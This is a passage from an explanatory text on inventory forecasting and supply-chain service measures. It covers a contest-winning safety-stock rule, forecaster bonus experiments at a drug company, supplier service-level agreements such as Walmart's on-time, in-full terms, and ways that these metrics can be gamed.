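The 0.967 is the safety factor for the contest's critical ratio of 83%. The number φ sets the size of the buffer, and Szabłowski chose the value that gave the lowest total cost on earlier data.

Suppose a shop has 6 units left, with 7 arriving next week and 9 the week after, and the forecasts for the three weeks are 10, 8 and 9. The projected stock is 6 + 7 − 10 = 3 after the first week and 3 + 9 − 8 = 4 after the second. If φ is 1, the target is 9 + 0.967 × 3 = 11.9, so the shop orders 8 units to raise the projected stock from 4 to about the target.

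The rule rounds forecasts to whole units first, so for a slow seller with a forecast of 0.4, the forecast and the buffer are both 0 and the shop orders nothing. But if customers arrive at random and each buy one unit, the 83% quantile of demand for that product is 1.

Szabłowski's total cost was €3,763. The organisers' benchmark, which used a seasonally weighted 13-week moving average and ordered enough to cover four weeks, cost €4,334, or 15% more. The saving averaged €0.95 per combination across the 599 combinations, slightly less than the cost of one lost sale.

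The win shows that an ordinary forecast with a simple buffer can be very competitive. Costs still matter to the design, because Szabłowski used them to set both the safety factor and φ. The method is the least invasive change in the table, and it used one value of φ for all 599 combinations. The data also suited the method, since 43% of weekly sales were zero and direct ordering had done poorly on irregular demand in Belgium.

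The contest doesn't establish whether separate stages beat the alternatives. Szabłowski compares the winning cost only with the benchmark's, and doesn't report the runner-up's cost or compare the entrants' accuracy. A rival who trained on cost could have finished close behind, and the winner's forecast may not have been the most accurate.

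## Using the two measures as targets for planners and suppliers

Companies also use accuracy and service measures to reward planners, sales staff and suppliers. People try to improve the figures they are judged on, and the easiest way to do so can make the forecast or the service worse.

### Bonuses for forecasters

Sales staff often know the most about future demand, but they have a reason to exaggerate it. A high forecast leads to more stock and fewer missed sales, while another department pays for the unsold stock. A planner paid on percentage error has the opposite incentive, because that measure favours low forecasts.

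*Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2006) traces departments' forecast biases to their conflicting incentives and to gaps in what each department knows. In its case study, the electronics company Leitax successfully used consensus forecasting, in which departments agree on one forecast. INSEAD's *Making the Crowd Wiser* uses the case to illustrate the benefit of collecting everyone's information in one folder before anyone makes a forecast. Sharing information fills the gaps in knowledge but doesn't remove departments' incentive to exaggerate.

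*Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017), a thesis that extends joint work with Thonemann and Slikker, examines what happened when a company changed the reward. Product managers at a large drug company (called PharmaCo in the thesis) forecast demand three months ahead. Their forecasts for four example products were 16% too high on average. Their bonus depended 38% on revenue and market share and not at all on forecasting.

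In January 2010, PharmaCo's sales unit in one European country tied 6% of its product managers' bonus to forecast accuracy. The bonus was about 12% of salary, so only about 0.7% of salary depended on accuracy. The table compares the year before the company announced the change with the year after it took effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, prescription medicines | 71.0% | 72.2% |
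| Accuracy, non-prescription products | 55.2% | 62.6% |
| Forecasts that were too high, prescription medicines | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| Forecasts that were too high, non-prescription products | 68.6% | 55.4% |

A government price cut disrupted orders for prescription medicines in May and June 2010. Leaving out those months in both years, Scheele estimates that accuracy for these products rose by 3.9 percentage points. The pilot had no comparison group, and PharmaCo introduced a new inventory policy at the same time, so the bonus may not explain the whole improvement. One head of product management thought having to discuss a missed target with the boss mattered most. The results don't show whether service fell as forecasts came down and the hidden buffer shrank.

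PharmaCo's accuracy measure could encourage product managers to forecast too low if more money depended on it. The measure was 100% minus the absolute percentage error, with a minimum of zero. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150 units. An unbiased forecast of 100 scores 0% when demand is 50 and 67% when it is 150, for an average of 33%. A forecast of 50 averages 67%, so a product manager could double the average score by forecasting half of expected demand.

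### An experiment with penalties

Scheele also tested incentives on 64 students, half playing salespeople and half production planners. In each round, a salesperson saw the mean demand for a product and sent a planner a forecast, which didn't have to be truthful. The planner then decided how much to make. Actual demand varied randomly around the mean, and the planner lost 10 points for each unit short or left over, so the planner's best quantity was the mean. The salesperson earned points for each unit sold and, in most versions, lost points for forecast errors.

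Mean demand averaged about 100 units. Positive distortions in the table mean that salespeople forecast too much.

| Bonus per unit sold | Penalty per unit too high | Penalty per unit too low | Average distortion, units | Planner's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | +40.7 | 374 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | +13.3 | 308 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | +6.9 | 280 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | +3.9 | 267 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | +1.2 | 285 |
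| 10 | 8 | 2 | −8.4 | 288 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | −16.7 | 298 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | −14.8 | 284 |

Without a penalty, salespeople added 41 units to the mean, and planners subtracted 39 from the forecast. Production was therefore about right on average, but the planners' costs were 40% higher than in the cheapest version. They couldn't tell how much each salesperson had exaggerated, so they made too much in some rounds and too little in others. A company that cuts every sales forecast by the same percentage has a similar problem.

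According to a University of Cologne summary, penalising over-forecasting more heavily than under-forecasting worked best. In this experiment, a small difference in penalties gave the most truthful forecasts, but larger differences made salespeople forecast too little. Planners' costs were lowest with equal penalties of 10. Different groups of students tested equal and unequal penalties, so small differences in cost between the two may not be meaningful.

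### Service terms in supply contracts

A service-level agreement between a retailer and a supplier has to specify a measure, the period over which the retailer calculates it, a threshold and the consequence of missing it. Chen and Thomas (2018), in *Inventory Allocation in the Presence of Service-Level Agreements*, examined 70 such agreements. Under some, the retailer assessed each order separately, and under others it assessed a longer period. The required fill rate was 100% in some agreements and lower in others, and the charge for falling short could be a flat fee, a fee for each missing unit, or both.

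The examples in the table come from *Service-Level Agreement with Dynamic Inventory Policy* (Hosseinifard, Shao and Talluri) and *A Review and Analysis of Service Level Agreements and Chargebacks* (Chen, 2018). The retailers may have changed their terms since.

| Retailer | When the supplier pays | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| CVS Pharmacy, 2017 | It supplies less than 95% of orders in a month | Fixed sum |
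| A drugstore chain | Less than 96% of the units on an order arrive by the due date | $150 per order |
| A bookseller | Any units are missing from an order | $200 per order |
| Pep Boys, 2018 | Its fill rate is below target | 5% of the cost of items not shipped |
| Advance Auto Parts, 2019 | Its fill rate is below its individual goal | 10% of the cost of the units needed to reach the goal |

Retailers also earn income from these charges, which can tempt them to overcharge. In 2005, suppliers accused the department store Saks Fifth Avenue of improperly collecting about $20 million, partly for late and incomplete deliveries. According to Chen, Saks announced after an internal investigation that it would return at least $21.5 million.

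### Walmart's on-time, in-full rules

Walmart introduced its on-time, in-full (OTIF) programme in 2017. *Walmart's OTIF Performance Metrics* (Petty, 2024) gives the monthly goals for Walmart's US stores from February 2024. Suppliers that arrange their own transport must deliver 90% of cases on time, and early cases count as failures. When Walmart arranges the transport, suppliers must have 98% of cases ready for collection by the appointment time. Both groups must supply 95% of the cases ordered. The on-time and in-full goals had both been 98% since 2020, according to RetailWire's *Walmart Offers Vendors a Slight Break on Delivery Thresholds* (2024).

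The charge is 3% of the cost of the goods not delivered on time and in full. In an example from *Walmart OTIF* (Carter, 2024), a supplier ships 85 cases of a 100-case order a week late and pays 3% of the cost of both the 85 late cases and the 15 missing ones. ShipCalm's *Walmart Vendor Compliance Guide*, which covers 2026, still gives the 3% charge but also refers to a 98% threshold, so suppliers should check the goals in their own agreements.

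Carter adds that Walmart waives a month's charges if they total less than $1,000. The charge on a $20 case is 60 cents, so a supplier with orders for 10,000 such cases a month could leave out 1,666 of them, deliver the other 83% on time and pay nothing. For a small supplier, the risk of losing sales and shelf space is probably a much stronger reason to deliver in full than the charge.

The in-full score also measures deliveries against Walmart's orders, not against what shoppers wanted. If Walmart orders too much, a supplier can score 100% by delivering the full order, even though some of the goods won't sell.

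### Meeting the figure without serving customers better

When a contract measures service by the number of orders completed, a supplier short of stock can improve its score by filling small orders first. Suppose it has 10 units in stock to fill one order for 10 units and ten orders for one unit each. It could complete ten of the eleven orders by filling the small ones, but only one by filling the large one. Either way it supplies half the units requested, but under this contract the customer with the large order will usually have to wait.

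A flat fee can also discourage partial deliveries. Under the drugstore chain's terms, a supplier with 95 of the 100 units on an order owes $150 whether it delivers 95 units or none. If another customer wants the 95 units, the supplier can avoid a second charge by sending them to that customer.

When service is measured over a longer period, suppliers can also cut costs by adjusting their stock to their record so far. Hosseinifard and colleagues model a supplier that can change its stock every day, discards any leftovers and pays a fixed penalty if it has too few good days, meaning days when it meets demand in full. Suppose the contract requires eight good days out of ten. By the last morning, a supplier with eight or nine good days has already met the target, and one with six or fewer can't reach it, so the cheapest choice for either is to hold no stock. Only a supplier with exactly seven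 good days has a reason to stock up. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5 units, a leftover unit costs 1 and the penalty is 50, the best stock for that supplier is 9 units.

Real suppliers can rarely empty and refill their shelves so quickly, especially with long lead times. But if a monthly score regularly recovers in the last few days, or falls once the target is sure to be met, the daily figures are worth checking.

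Liang and Atkins (2013), in *Designing service level agreements for inventory management*, recommend charges that rise with the size of the shortfall, because these greatly reduce such gaming. They also advise setting the threshold for these charges close to the target. They argue that this works better than a generous allowance, which might seem fairer because luck affects service.

The best length for the review period depends on whether suppliers face fixed or proportional penalties and bonuses. In the simulations by Hosseinifard and colleagues, longer periods improved average service under fixed terms, even though suppliers could adjust their stock strategically, but reduced it under proportional terms.

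Katok, Thomas and Davis (2008), in *Inventory Service-Level Agreements as Coordination Mechanisms*, tested review periods on 76 students and eight supply-chain managers. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and each unit left over or short cost 1. Participants chose one stock level for the whole review period and earned a bonus if they reached a 95% fill rate. The table shows the students' average stock levels, with the most profitable level in brackets.

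| Bonus per demand period | Review every 2 periods | Review every 8 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 (50) | 52 (50) |
| 5 | 59 (54) | 63 (51) |
| 25 | 68 (70) | 79 (86) |
| 50 | 82 (92) | 86 (88) |

Larger bonuses led to more stock, and longer reviews did too with the two larger bonuses. With the largest bonus, students should have held more stock under the short review but held less. Katok and colleagues think this was because results over eight periods were a more reliable guide to whether the stock was adequate. Under the short review, students also tended to raise their stock after high demand, although past demand did not help predict future demand. The managers' stock did not clearly differ between review lengths, but there were too few managers to rule out a difference.

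### Which measures companies use

Most of the survey evidence on company practice is old. The surveys Gneiting lists date from 2007 or earlier, and about half of the businesses in them used percentage errors. Chen cites a 2007 survey of 100 leading retail and consumer-goods companies, 67% of which charged suppliers for missing service requirements.

The 70 contracts that Chen and Thomas collected show more directly how service is measured. According to Hosseinifard and colleagues, 73% required complete delivery on the due date, and 79% used review periods shorter than two weeks. All the contracts came from US retailers, so they may not represent those of manufacturers or spare-parts depots.

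Neither source shows how many companies review accuracy and service together. PharmaCo, despite its size, tracked accuracy but not bias when Scheele began the study. It also weighted every product equally in its average.

### Who should answer for what

At PharmaCo, product managers had the final say on the forecast, but demand and supply managers who mistrusted it changed the orders and stock levels instead. One demand manager believed demand managers could forecast better, but feared that product managers would then blame them for every shortage. The textbook chapter *Sales and operations planning* warns that forecasts become part of office politics when people confuse them with decisions.

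A company can reduce this problem by making one person responsible for each part of the process:

| Responsibility | Who answers for it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and error | Demand planner | Bias and RMSE of total demand over the protection period |
| Manual changes to the forecast | The person who made them, often in sales | Bias and error with and without the changes |
| Buffer size | Inventory planner | Safety stock, and how often forecast errors exceed it |
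| Service achieved | Head of supply chain | Fill rate or complete-order fill rate, with the causes of failures |
| Service target and stock budget | Senior manager over sales, operations and finance | Service, stock value and lost sales |

The demand planner shouldn't be paid on percentage error. A bonus for sales staff based on availability should also account for the cost of leftover stock, because otherwise sales staff can gain by raising the forecast at another department's expense. PharmaCo's experience suggests starting with a small bonus and discussing the results regularly.

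The company should review bias, error, stock and service together, for the same items and dates. A single stockout is rarely enough to blame anyone. With its 90% cycle service target, the coffee shop should expect about two stockouts in 20 separate three-week periods, so five would be a reason to investigate. If demand averaged 15 bags more than the forecast, the demand planner should correct the forecast. If the forecast was right on average but the errors varied more than expected, the inventory planner should increase the buffer. If neither the forecast nor the buffer was wrong, late deliveries are a likely cause. If service is above target and stock is too high, the company should first check whether someone has started adding a hidden buffer to the forecast.
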